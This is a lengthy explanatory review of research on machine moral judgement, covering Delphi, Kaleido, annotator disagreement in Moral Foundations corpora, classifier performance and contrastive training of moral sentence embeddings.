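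Averaging works for some questions, such as the weight of an ox, where the average of a crowd's guesses may be very close and anyone can check it on a scale. Talat and colleagues argue that morality has no comparable check, and that majorities can be badly wrong, as with prejudice against Roma people in parts of Europe. Societies correct such views through argument, but nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it accountable.

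In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. Treating the most common opinion as binding would take a further argument, which they do not make. Talat and colleagues also object that conflicting judgements are normal in a survey but make a set of norms inconsistent. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral philosophers often start from conflicting intuitions and revise them until they fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi does not resolve conflicts this way.

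The comparison with a survey would be more convincing if Delphi's output, like a survey result, included percentages and a description of the respondents. Instead, Delphi outputs only a verdict such as "it's wrong". The journal version at least describes Delphi as predicting "the moral judgements of US participants". How people use the system matters too. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues used Delphi's scores to choose sentences for computer-written stories, so the annotators' typical opinion directly shaped the stories. Percentages would not remove that difficulty. Fraser and colleagues ask what a machine should do if 70% of annotators think an act is right and 30% think it wrong.

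### What a majority label hides

Many datasets keep only the answer that most annotators gave. Suppose 55 out of 100 annotators call act A wrong and 99 call act B wrong. Both acts get the label "wrong", and a model that reproduces the labels perfectly will treat them alike.

With few annotators, the label for a divisive act also depends partly on chance. If a share p of a large population thinks an act is wrong, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen people say so is p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

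| | Act A | Act B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who call it wrong | 55% | 99% |
| Majority label | Wrong | Wrong |
| Chance that three people produce the label "wrong" | 57% | Over 99.9% |
| Chance that all three agree | 26% | 97% |

If three people voted on act A, the majority would label it "not wrong" about 43% of the time. About a quarter of the time, all three would agree, and even someone who checked the individual votes would see no sign of the dispute.

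A model can learn how annotators split if it trains on all their votes. Let q be the probability that it assigns to "wrong". With 55% of the votes for "wrong", the usual training loss for act A is −(0.55 log q + 0.45 log(1 − q)), which is lowest at q = 0.55. If the model trains only on the majority label, the loss is −log q, which is lowest at q = 1. Jiang and colleagues kept conflicting answers from different annotators for Delphi+, a later version of Delphi, but the system still outputs one verdict per question.

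A single moral judgment can leave out public disagreement, as Delphi's answers about abortion show. Fraser and colleagues report that an early version of Delphi answered "It's murder" to "Aborting a baby", while a later one answered "It's acceptable". In a 2021 Pew Research Center poll, 59% of Americans said that abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% that it should be illegal. The poll was about legality rather than morality, but neither of Delphi's answers reflects such a division.

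An average preserves more information than a majority label. If 55% of people call act A wrong and 99% call act B wrong, the majority label is "wrong" for both, but counting "wrong" as −1 and "not wrong" as +1 gives averages of −0.10 and −0.98. If people can give graded ratings, however, −0.10 could mean either that opinion is split or that everyone mildly disapproves. The full distribution of ratings would distinguish these cases, but it would not show why people disagree.

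### Listing the considerations

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces Kaleido, a model that lists the considerations for and against an action. For lying to protect a friend's feelings, it can list the friend's well-being in favor and honesty against. Its training data consist of 218,000 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 generated for 31,000 situations, which came from questions people had typed into Delphi's public demo. In a check of a tenth of the data, all three annotators approved 91% of the entries.

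The full system generates 100 candidates for a situation, drops those with low relevance scores, and removes near-duplicates. It marks each remaining item as supporting the act, opposing it, or either, depending on context. Human evaluators preferred the largest version's lists to GPT-4's in 58% of comparisons. Such a system could produce support for any act, so Sorensen and colleagues tested it on ten clearly bad acts and ten clearly good ones. It produced nothing in favour of the bad acts or against the good ones.

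Kaleido can turn its list back into one score by multiplying each item's relevance by its degree of support or opposition and adding the results. In an invented example, honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and a support of −0.8, and the friend's well-being has 0.8 and +0.9. The total is −0.72 + 0.72 = 0, the same as for an act with no moral significance. A user who has the list can change the weights, as Anna and Ben would need to in the housing example. Sorensen and colleagues also found that the system's output was more evenly divided between support and opposition for acts that people consider ambiguous or controversial, although they had not trained it to predict controversy.

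Kaleido's relevance scores are the weakest part. They correlated at only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share of people who considered an item relevant, probably because Kaleido was trained to predict which items GPT-4 would list. Kaleido is therefore better at identifying considerations than at estimating how much weight people give them.

### Comparing the spread of judgements

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models reproduce human disagreement. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Because models train on Reddit, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each dilemma and kept only those it no longer linked to the forum. They put each dilemma to a model once for every human judgement, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the human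 share. If 55% of people found an act acceptable and the model always answered "acceptable", the gap would be 45 percentage points.

OpenAI's models had an average gap of about 25 points, and a panel that pooled several companies' models had a gap of 22 points. The gap was small on dilemmas where people agreed, but reached about 34 points for OpenAI's models on the most divisive ones. On those, even the best models often gave the same answer every time, usually "acceptable".

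Russo and colleagues also used Kaleido to extract the values mentioned in the explanations, then sorted those values into 60 groups. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some difference is unsurprising, since thousands of commenters will express themselves in more varied ways than a few models answering repeatedly.

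Russo and colleagues added to each prompt a few values that people often mention on the topic, which reduced the average gap from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divisive dilemmas. The values came from comments in the same dataset, so the method may work less well elsewhere. Profiles based on the moral foundations didn't reduce the gap, which the researchers attributed to the foundations being too broad.

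Newer models may be even less divided. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, asking about each one 60 times. At most companies, newer models kept to the rules more consistently than older ones. A 2023 study had found models closer to evenly split. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas and sorted the results into rule-keeping, divided and rule-breaking. GPT-4o-mini came closest, matching the human category on 13 of the 20, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched on 10. The sample is too small to rank the models, but both often differed from people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for dilemmas about self-driving cars, finding that larger models share people's average preferences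 but apply them almost without exception.

Models can also agree with people's verdicts while giving different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) asked people and models to judge 500 short cases and, for some of them, to choose reasons from a list of ten principles based partly on Ross's duties. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88 to 89% of verdicts.

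Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges' reasons by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number either chose. If one chose harm and honesty and the other chose harm and justice, the overlap would be 1/3. For everyday moral cases, the average overlap was 0.35 between a person and a model, 0.42 between two people, and 0.69 between two of the leading models. The gap between models and people is modest, since people often disagree with one another about reasons. The models differ from people more in how closely they agree with one another. Machidon and colleagues caution that the reasons a model states may not be what produced its verdict.

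### What one score does well

A model can learn to produce a single score from relatively few examples. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with about 1,400, only 0.1% of its training examples. Scores also make texts and systems easy to compare, whereas two lists of values have no obvious order until someone decides how much each value matters. Scores can also follow average opinion fairly well, and MoralDirection's had a correlation of 0.78 with people's answers. A single score may be enough for a task such as sorting many messages for human review.

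A model trained to give verdicts may also predict them better than one that adds up considerations. When Sorensen and colleagues used Kaleido's summed scores to predict the labels in four parts of the Norm Bank, accuracy ranged from 48% to 78%, compared with 78% to 87% for Delphi. Delphi had an advantage because, unlike Kaleido, it was trained on examples from those four parts.

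## How are moral foundations labelled and detected in text?

To test whether a model's vectors distinguish care from loyalty, researchers need texts already labelled as care or loyalty. Some take the labels from word lists, some from students who read thousands of posts, and some from short scenarios that psychologists wrote to fit one foundation each. Errors in the labels carry over into the results that rely on them.

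### Dictionaries and averaged word vectors

The Moral Foundations Dictionary lists nearly 600 words under the foundations they suggest, and a program counts how many of a text's words fall under each foundation. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares it with two successors. Version 2.0 has more than 2,000 words, including words chosen by experts and similar terms found with a word-vector model. The extended dictionary has about 3,200 words, based on passages that readers highlighted in news articles, and can give one word a weight on several foundations.

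The three lists share few words. The original and version 2.0 have 281 words in common, less than half of the original, and about 90% of the extended dictionary appears in neither. Version 2.0 includes "deify" but not "deified". It also puts "father" under authority and "mother" under care, so a post can score for care just by mentioning someone's mother. People often express a concern without using any of its typical words. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, give the example of a fan who promises to support a team forever, win or lose.

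Word vectors can help when a text contains none of the seed words. Researchers average the vectors of the text's words and take the cosine similarity between that average and each foundation's seed-word average, as the introduction described for single words. As an invented example, suppose "protect" is (2, 4) and "compassion" is (4, 4), so that care averages (3, 4), while the seed words for fairness average (4, 3). If the words of "He sheltered strangers" average (0, 5), the text scores 20 / 25 = 0.8 for care and 15 / 25 = 0.6 for fairness, although it contains no seed word. One weakness is that the foundation averages can be similar to each other. Here their cosine similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96, so many texts will be about equally close to both. Averaging also ignores word order and captures little of the effect of negation, so "He never sheltered strangers" would score almost the same.

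### The Twitter and Reddit corpora

Most trained classifiers rely on human labels instead. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) provides the largest collection, with 35,108 tweets on seven topics: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray, the 2016 US presidential election, hate speech, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. Between three and eight trained students labelled each tweet with any of the ten virtue and vice poles it expressed, or as nonmoral. Of the 13 annotators whose politics the researchers recorded, ten were liberal to some degree.

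Because moral language was too rare for random sampling, Hoover and colleagues used averaged word vectors to select tweets. For each topic, they took the 500 tweets closest to each of the ten poles, then added 500 with unremarkable scores. Much of the corpus therefore consists of tweets that an embedding method had placed near a foundation's seed words. Foundations may be easier to separate in these tweets than in ordinary ones.

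The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus contains 16,123 comments from 12 forums on US politics, French politics and everyday life. Trager and colleagues drew about half of them from the top 5% on a similar word-vector score. At least three trained students labelled each comment. The labels follow the revised version of MFT, with equality and proportionality in place of fairness, and do not distinguish virtues from vices. Students could also choose "thin morality" for comments that call something right or wrong without indicating a foundation. They applied this label to 2,414 comments, compared with 2,032 for care, the most common foundation. A one-scale representation would lose little by reducing the "thin morality" comments to a score, because they express only a verdict.

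### From several annotators to one label

In both corpora, a text gets an official label if at least half of its annotators chose it, so two votes are enough with either three or four annotators. Among the election tweets with an even number of annotators, 61% of the official labels came from ties. Nguyen and colleagues use a looser rule, under which one annotator is enough. If 30% of all possible annotators would see purity in a certain tweet, the tweet would get that label under the half rule 22% of the time with three annotators and 35% with four. Under the looser rule, it would get the label 66% of the time with three and 76% with four.

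Agreement is also harder to measure than it looks, because most texts lack any given foundation. Suppose two annotators read 100 tweets and each marks ten for purity, but only three of those are the same. They agree on 86 tweets: three that both marked and 83 that neither did. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82. Fleiss's kappa, the usual measure, subtracts chance agreement and divides by the most that remains possible:

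kappa = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

PABAK, a version of kappa adjusted for rare labels, ignores how often annotators use the label. The annotators agree on 86% of items, so PABAK is 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72, and judgements that look poor on unadjusted kappa look good on PABAK.

The Twitter corpus has this pattern. Across topics, kappa for purity ranges from 0.10 to 0.28, while PABAK ranges from 0.76 to 0.98. Kappa for harm ranges from 0.18 to 0.46. The table gives PABAK for whole foundations, from *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025), beside the share of Reddit comments that each rule labels. The looser rule's figures come from Nguyen and colleagues, who used a slightly larger release of the corpus.

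| Foundation | PABAK, Twitter | PABAK, Reddit | Reddit comments, half rule | Reddit comments, any annotator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 0.71 | 0.67 | 12.6% | 26.5% |
| Fairness | 0.63 | 0.64 | at most 14.3% | 29.5% |
| Loyalty | 0.62 | 0.82 | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| Authority | 0.52 | 0.78 | 6.5% | 19.2% |
| Purity | 0.58 | 0.83 | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Purity has the highest PABAK on Reddit and is also the rarest label, which suggests that annotators mainly agree about where it is absent. Switching to the looser rule doubles the number of comments labelled as care but multiplies the number labelled as purity by about five. This means that most comments labelled as purity by at least one annotator were not given that label by most of the others.

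Some of this disagreement is systematic. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, trained BERT on the individual labels in the Twitter corpus and gave it extra parameters for each annotator. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of texts a classifier marks that have the label) and recall (the share of labelled texts it finds). Average F1 for predicting a given annotator's labels rose from 0.63 to 0.73, with the largest gains for authority and purity. A simpler version, which learned only how readily each person uses each label, reached 0.67. So part of the disagreement comes from how readily annotators use the labels, and part from how they read particular tweets.

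### Scenarios written for one foundation

Psychologists avoid some of this ambiguity by writing their own texts. In 2015, Scott Clifford and colleagues published the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence scenarios that each violate a single foundation. In one, a soccer player fakes a foul (fairness). In another, a film star endorses a foreign dictator's criticism of the United States (loyalty). They used volunteers' ratings to check that the scenarios grouped as intended.

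Xie, Hirst and Xu (2020), in *Contextualized moral inference*, used 132 vignettes to compare ways of representing text. With Sentence-BERT vectors, a simple classifier chose the right one of five foundations 66% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. Its accuracy was 32% with averaged word vectors, but 59% with the vector of the main verb alone, so much of the success may come from verbs that are typical of one foundation. The classifier put the vignette about the film star under authority, perhaps because it contains the word "dictator".

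A newer set of 229 short acts, from *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), suggests that people also find such texts fairly clear. Three annotators chose a main foundation for each act, and at least one of them found several foundations equally plausible in only 15 cases. However, purpose-written texts don't reproduce the mixed motives, sarcasm and missing context of real posts. The vignettes also describe only violations, so they can't be used to test whether a model connects a vice such as betrayal with the corresponding virtue.

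### Classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar topics

Hoover and colleagues tested several methods on the Twitter corpus, training a classifier on the output of each. Averaged word vectors detected moral content of any kind with an F1 of 0.71, ahead of the original dictionary (0.61) and version 2.0 (0.66), but reached only 0.24 for purity, behind both dictionaries (0.30 and 0.33). A neural network trained directly on the tweets did best on both tasks, with 0.80 and 0.41. It is easier to detect whether a text is moral than which concern it expresses, as with the single words in the introduction.

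BERT improved on these results, but its performance drops on text from elsewhere. Trager and colleagues trained it on one corpus and tested it on both:

| Foundation | Twitter, tested on Twitter | Reddit, tested on Twitter | Reddit, tested on Reddit | Twitter, tested on Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Loyalty | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Authority | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
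| Purity | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The table omits fairness because the two corpora define it differently. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) attributes such drops to differences between datasets in how common each foundation is. Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023) compared the seven Twitter topics in *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* and found that vocabulary is another likely cause.

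Liscio's group reported in 2022 that classifiers perform best on a new topic when they are trained first on other topics and then on examples from the new one. In 2023 the group trained seven BERT models this way, each finishing on a different topic, and tested each on the other six. F1 ranged from 0.11 on the hate speech tweets, about 90% of which have no moral label, to 0.88 on Black Lives Matter. These scores are probably higher than they would be on an unfamiliar topic, because every model had already been trained on the test topic.

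Liscio and colleagues identified the words the models relied on by measuring how much each word's presence changed the predicted labels. "Embarrassing" was among the strongest signs of degradation, the vice pole of purity, in the model trained last on the Baltimore protests, but it had no effect in the model trained last on Hurricane Sandy. An embarrassing event need not degrade anything sacred, so the Baltimore model had probably learned how people wrote about those protests. Only 28 of the 5,593 Baltimore tweets are labelled degradation, so a few repeated phrases could have had a large influence. Such a model might do well on more tweets about the protests but mislabel a post about an embarrassing school play as degradation. Across pairs of topics, the more the models differed in which words they relied on, the worse they did on each other's topic (a correlation of −0.79).

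Later classifiers are trained on more varied text. Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) trained *MoralBERT* on tweets, Reddit comments and Facebook posts about vaccination. On text from the same sources, its average F1 was 11 to 32% higher than that of a dictionary, a word-vector method and GPT-4. They also trained a version in which they adjusted the vectors to make it harder for a second classifier to identify the platform a text came from. On a platform left out of training, this version did better than the ordinary one but only about as well as GPT-4, which had no special training.

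Preniqi and colleagues also plotted BERT's vectors and found that texts grouped by platform, even more clearly when they removed the nonmoral texts. Anyone searching such a mixture for moral structure without using labels could easily find the difference between Twitter and Reddit instead.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier, Mformer, on 87,135 texts from Twitter, Reddit and the news. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a text with a given foundation above one without it) was 4 to 12% higher than that of earlier methods on those sources, and up to 17% higher on four other datasets. Variety in the training text evidently helps. However, Mformer was trained on the looser labels, so its scores are not comparable with those of classifiers trained on the half rule.

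### Large language models as annotators

The rule for counting a label as correct can reverse the result of a comparison. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), Skorski and Landowska asked Claude Sonnet 4 and other models to label the Twitter and Reddit corpora, and counted a label as correct if any annotator had chosen it. For loyalty on Twitter, Claude reached an F1 of 0.43, compared with 0.70 for a specially trained classifier and 0.54 for one trained only on Reddit. For fairness, Claude scored 0.67, higher than the Reddit-trained classifier's 0.63. Claude missed 65% of the tweets labelled for purity. The researchers concluded that specialised training was still better.

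A month later, *Beyond Human Judgment* reported that Claude missed 8% of purity cases on Twitter, while the average human annotator missed 59%. Skorski and Landowska estimated the correct labels and each annotator's reliability together, giving more weight to annotators who tended to match the estimated labels. Claude and two other leading models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. However, the method treated the model as an extra annotator, so its own answers helped determine which labels counted as correct.

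The researchers also had an expert check posts in which the models found far more moral content than people had, and the expert mostly agreed with the models. In one post, a commenter condemns a therapist for telling a client's secrets to a friend. No annotator had marked a foundation, but Claude marked all five, including purity, on the grounds that the commenter treats confidentiality as sacred. Each choice is defensible, but labelling this broadly does little to help tell the foundations apart.

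### What disagreement means for embeddings

Suppose two annotators each mark ten tweets for purity, and three of those tweets are the same. A probe that copied one annotator perfectly would have an F1 of 2 × 3 / (10 + 10) = 0.30 against the other. A low score for purity may therefore be due to the labels, even when the vectors are good. Combining labels from several annotators makes them more stable, but doesn't resolve disagreements between people who read a text differently.

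Hoover and colleagues' coding guide includes the example of a post saying that everything going on with abortion these days is reprehensible. The post probably expresses a fairness concern about women's rights if a secular liberal wrote it, but it may express purity if the writer was a conservative Christian. Its sentence embedding is the same in both cases because the words are the same, so the embedding can't be used to tell which concern the author had in mind.

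Hoover and colleagues found that annotators agreed reasonably well on whether a concern was present in a text, but much less on which concern was dominant. This is a problem for studies that assign each text to one foundation. If researchers force a choice between loyalty and authority, they will label many texts almost arbitrarily, and we should expect the two groups of vectors to overlap.

This applies to Park and colleagues' contrastive training on the Twitter corpus, and to translated versions of these corpora, which keep the original labels. A fair test would compare a probe's score for each foundation with the score one annotator gets when predicting another's labels. It would also report results separately for texts on which all annotators agreed. If loyalty and authority still overlapped in those texts, on topics absent from the probe's training data, the overlap would more likely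 come from the vectors than from the labels.

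## How does contrastive training build a moral embedding space?

Contrastive learning changes a model's vectors, whereas a probe only looks for a property in them. Researchers choose pairs of texts that should lie close together and pairs that should lie far apart, then train the model so that its vectors fit those choices better. Schramowski and colleagues had found a right–wrong scale in sentence embeddings without any moral training. Park and colleagues applied contrastive learning to the Twitter corpus. They wanted to know whether the ten virtues and vices of MFT also separate on their own, or only after training with labels.

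### Training on pairs and triples

Their method comes from *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021), which describes two ways to train a sentence encoder such as BERT, one with labels and one without.

The unsupervised version needs only a list of sentences. Models like BERT normally train with dropout, which sets a random 10% or so of the numbers inside the model to zero so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. Gao and colleagues put each sentence through the model twice. Dropout zeroes different numbers each time, so the two vectors differ slightly. They form a positive pair, which training should bring together. The other sentences in the same batch (the small group processed together) serve as negatives, which training should push away.

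Training a model to match a sentence with itself depends heavily on the random differences that dropout creates between the sentence's two vectors. After this training, BERT scored 82.5 out of 100 on a standard test of whether similarity scores agree with human ratings. When Gao and colleagues used the same dropout pattern both times, which made the two vectors identical, the score was 43.6.

The supervised version uses triples of a reference sentence, a positive and a negative. Gao and colleagues took theirs from datasets in which people read a sentence, then wrote one that must be true if the first is true (the positive) and one that must be false (the negative). This version scored 86.2 on the same test.

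For a single triple, let s⁺ be the cosine similarity between the reference and the positive, and s⁻ the similarity between the reference and the negative. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s⁻/τ)) ]

The temperature τ controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects the loss. Suppose τ is 0.05, the positive has a similarity of 0.6 and the negative 0.5. Dividing by τ gives 12 and 10, so the fraction is e¹² / (e¹² + e¹⁰) = 0.88, and the loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13. If the negative has a similarity of 0.65 instead, its exponent is 13, the fraction falls to 0.27, and the loss rises to 1.31, about ten times as much. Training reduces the loss by moving the positive closer, the negative further away, or both.

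A higher temperature makes the loss less sensitive. At 0.1, the same two cases give losses of 0.31 and 0.97. Gao and colleagues got their best results at 0.05. Park and colleagues tried three temperatures and chose 0.05 for unsupervised training and 0.1 for supervised training.

The full loss also adds the positives and negatives of every other triple in the batch to the denominator. Park and colleagues used batches of 32 triples, so each reference tweet had 62 extra negatives, whatever their labels. The loss therefore pushes apart tweets about harm that are in different triples, although training is meant to group them. The push is strongest between tweets that are already close, which will often have the same label. This may be one reason the clusters are fairly loose.

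### Choosing triples from tweets with several labels

A tweet in the corpus can have more than one label, so it isn't obvious which tweets count as its opposites. Park and colleagues always chose a positive with exactly the same labels as the reference. They used two policies for choosing negatives. The "opposite" policy picks a tweet with the other pole of the same foundations, and the "outside" policy picks one whose labels belong to different foundations. The table shows their example, a reference tweet labelled harm and betrayal, with invented tweets.

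| Role | Labels | Invented tweet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | Harm, betrayal | They left their own neighbours to drown |
| Positive | Harm, betrayal | He sold out his unit and good men died |
| Negative, "opposite" policy | Care, loyalty | We feed our own and nurse them when they're sick |
| Negative, "outside" policy | Cheating, purity | They fiddle their taxes while we keep the Sabbath holy |

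Park and colleagues applied each policy to half of the training tweets. Where possible, they preferred negatives with more of the unwanted labels, so they chose a tweet labelled care and loyalty before one labelled only care. When suitable tweets ran out, they used nonmoral ones. Each tweet could appear in only one triple, and the process produced 5,304 triples, or 15,912 tweets. The unsupervised training used all 29,147 training tweets without their labels.

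The "opposite" policy separates harm from care but does not directly separate it from cheating, while the "outside" policy separates harm from cheating but not from care. Neither policy directly requires all the virtues to gather on one side and all the vices on the other, because an "outside" negative can come from either pole.

### Three embedding spaces

Park and colleagues compared vectors from an off-the-shelf SimCSE model, a model trained on the tweets without supervision, and a model trained with supervision on the labelled triples. They first plotted the training tweets with UMAP, a method that compresses vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. In the supervised space, each virtue and vice formed a visible cluster. The virtues lay on one side and the vices on the other, often with a foundation's virtue and vice in mirrored positions. Nonmoral tweets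 were scattered throughout. The other two spaces had no visible clusters.

UMAP can make groups look more distinct than they are. Park (2023) also plotted the tweets with principal component analysis in the master's thesis behind the paper, *Constructing a Pluralist Moral Sentence Embedding Space using Contrastive Learning*. Training widened the gap between virtues and vices with this method too, but the separation was less clear than with UMAP.

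The similarity tables are easier to interpret. For each pair of labels, Park and colleagues averaged the cosine similarities between every tweet with the first label and every tweet with the second. The table gives some of the results for the training tweets, multiplied by 100.

| Pair of labels | Off-the-shelf | Unsupervised | Supervised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness and fairness | 29.7 | 25.1 | 77.9 |
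| Harm and harm | 22.0 | 22.3 | 56.9 |
| Fairness and cheating | 17.5 | 20.4 | 34.6 |
| Care and purity | 20.5 | 23.2 | 49.5 |
| Betrayal and subversion | 20.9 | 22.9 | 50.6 |
| Care and cheating | 10.4 | 18.3 | 4.7 |
| Nonmoral and nonmoral | 9.8 | 20.4 | 30.8 |

Supervised training brought tweets with the same label much closer together. Two care tweets had an average similarity of 81.2, compared with 26.1 after unsupervised training, while a care tweet and a cheating tweet averaged 4.7. The loss rewards high similarity between tweets with the same label, so high scores on the training tweets mainly confirm that the training worked.

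The gap between virtues and vices is more interesting because the policies did not directly train for it. The off-the-shelf space already had this gap. Tweets with two different virtues, or two different vices, had an average similarity of about 19, compared with 13 for a virtue and a vice. After supervised training, these averages were roughly 36 and 17. Training on ten labels therefore strengthened a simpler distinction that the model had already learned without any moral labels.

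The virtue and vice of the same foundation also ended up fairly close, even though the "opposite" policy pushed them apart in half of the triples. Pairs such as fairness and cheating averaged 30 in the supervised space, compared with 14 for a virtue and a vice from different foundations. Park and colleagues conclude that the model learned which virtue goes with which vice. People who praise fairness and people who complain of cheating often discuss the same events, which probably helps bring the pairs closer. Some tweets also have both labels, which raises the average automatically.

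### When closeness comes from the topic

Care and purity are largely unrelated in MFT, yet they are the closest pair of virtues that Park and colleagues single out. They looked for words shared by the two groups of tweets and found "god", especially in tweets about relief after Hurricane Sandy. People were praying for the victims, so concern for others and religious language appeared together. Betrayal and subversion tweets shared the words "Obama" and "protest".

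Comparing the tweets with single words helps separate the effects of topic and meaning. Park and colleagues calculated the same similarities for the words of the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0, which contains no hurricane tweets. In the supervised space, the similarity between care and purity fell from 49.5 for the tweets to 39.4 for the words, slightly below that between authority and purity (40.0). The unusual closeness of care and purity in the tweets therefore seems to come largely from the topic. The similarity between betrayal and subversion stayed at 51.0, and they were also the closest pair of different labels in the off-the-shelf space, at 32.8. Words for treachery and rebellion have related meanings, so American politics explains at most part of this similarity.

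Another pattern in the tweets does not hold for the dictionary words. Tweets with the same virtue were closer together (74 on average) than tweets with the same vice (56), but the averages for dictionary words were 52 for virtues and 55 for vices. The tweets therefore don't show that virtues are more coherent concepts than vices.

Individual errors also suggest that the model relies heavily on vocabulary. Park describes a tweet whose writer refuses to obey Putin. Annotators labelled it subversion, but a classifier using the supervised vectors labelled it authority. One of the tweet's nearest neighbours, with a similarity of 0.914, was also about obedience but took the opposite side, promising to obey Trump.

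### New tweets and dictionary words

Training can produce neat clusters by fitting peculiarities of the training examples, so Park and colleagues held out 10% of the tweets. The supervised model formed similar clusters with these, and the other two models again formed none. The average squared distance between the vectors of positive pairs was 0.77 for the supervised model and 1.49 for the off-the-shelf one. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so the average similarities were about 0.61 and 0.25. The supervised model's 0.61 is close to the average of 0.65 for training tweets with matching labels, so it placed matching tweets almost as close together when it had not seen them in training.

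However, the new tweets came from the same seven topics as the training tweets, so a model could identify many care tweets just by detecting that they were about hurricane relief. A better test would use a topic left out of training, since the classifiers that Liscio and colleagues compared often relied on words specific to one topic. The tweets are also all in English and centre on the United States, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

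The dictionary test is a little further removed from the training data. Park and colleagues grouped the dictionary's words with k-means and compared the groups with the ten official lists. Their main measure, cluster purity, is the share of words that belong to the most common list in their cluster, and is unrelated to the purity foundation. If one cluster has four care words and one harm word, and another has three harm words and two care words, cluster purity is (4 + 3) / 10 = 0.7.

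They also calculated the silhouette coefficient, which measures how distinct the clusters are without using the lists. For each word, let a be its average distance to the other words in its cluster and b its average distance to the words in the nearest other cluster. The coefficient is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all words. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means words are on average no closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one.

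| Embedding space | Cluster purity, ten clusters | Silhouette, ten clusters | Number of clusters with the best silhouette | Best silhouette |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-the-shelf | 0.56 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.07 |
| Unsupervised | 0.45 | 0.03 | 15 | 0.04 |
| Supervised | 0.71 | 0.14 | 9 | 0.15 |

The supervised space matches the dictionary best, and its best number of clusters, nine, is close to the ten in MFT. But the clusters overlap heavily. A word has a silhouette of 0.15 if its own cluster is only 15% closer than the next one. Park and colleagues attribute the low values to the number of dimensions, because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar. That may be true, but it also means that the UMAP plots make the groups look more separate than they are.

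The off-the-shelf model's score of 0.56 deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because even without moral labels, more than half of the words landed in a cluster where their own list was the most common. The score may be partly inflated, since the dictionary's makers used a word-vector model to find some of its words, and such words would probably lie close together in another embedding space too.

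Park and colleagues take the off-the-shelf model's preference for two clusters as support for the earlier finding that embeddings distinguish "do's" from "don'ts". Cluster purity can't confirm this, because it measures how well the clusters match ten lists, not two. The similarity table for dictionary words is better evidence. In the off-the-shelf space, similarity averages 27 between words for two different vices, 18 between words for two different virtues, and 15 between a virtue word and a vice word. The distinction may still be broader than a moral one, since the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.58 in the OpenAI embedding model that Cho and colleagues tested.

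### What the space does not record

The thesis uses the MoralStrength dictionary, in which people rated words from 1 to 9 for how strongly they express the vice or virtue of a foundation, to test whether the supervised space records strength. If it did, two words of similar strength should be closer together than a strong word and a mild one. Park found correlations in the expected direction for all ten virtues and vices, but they were tiny, between −0.05 and −0.13, and none was statistically significant. This is unsurprising, because a triple records only which labels match. A vector can therefore help identify the kind of concern in a text even if it is nearly useless for judging how serious that concern is.

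The space also separates moral from nonmoral tweets poorly. When a simple classifier used the supervised vectors, half of its errors were moral tweets labeled as nonmoral, and another 31% were nonmoral tweets labeled as moral. Only 17% were confusions between foundations. Park and colleagues suggest that the separation is poor because the triples leave out most of the nonmoral tweets.

The labels are also part of the problem. A tweet counts as nonmoral when no label gets a majority, even if every annotator saw something moral in it. Park cites a tweet saying that nobody deserves the cruelty and violence in the world. Three annotators each chose a different label (fairness, care and harm), so the tweet counted as nonmoral and the classifier's prediction of harm counted as an error. Some of the nonmoral tweets scattered among the moral clusters may be there for the same reason.

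### Are human labels necessary?

Park and colleagues conclude that self-supervision, or training without human labels, is not enough to capture moral pluralism. Their evidence is that the supervised space forms clusters and the other two do not. The difference is large, but the unsupervised training had little chance of success because it rewards a model for recognising a tweet as itself and distinguishing it from every other tweet. Nothing in the loss would bring together a tweet about flood victims and one about an injured dog, even though both involve care. A different kind of training without labels might do better.

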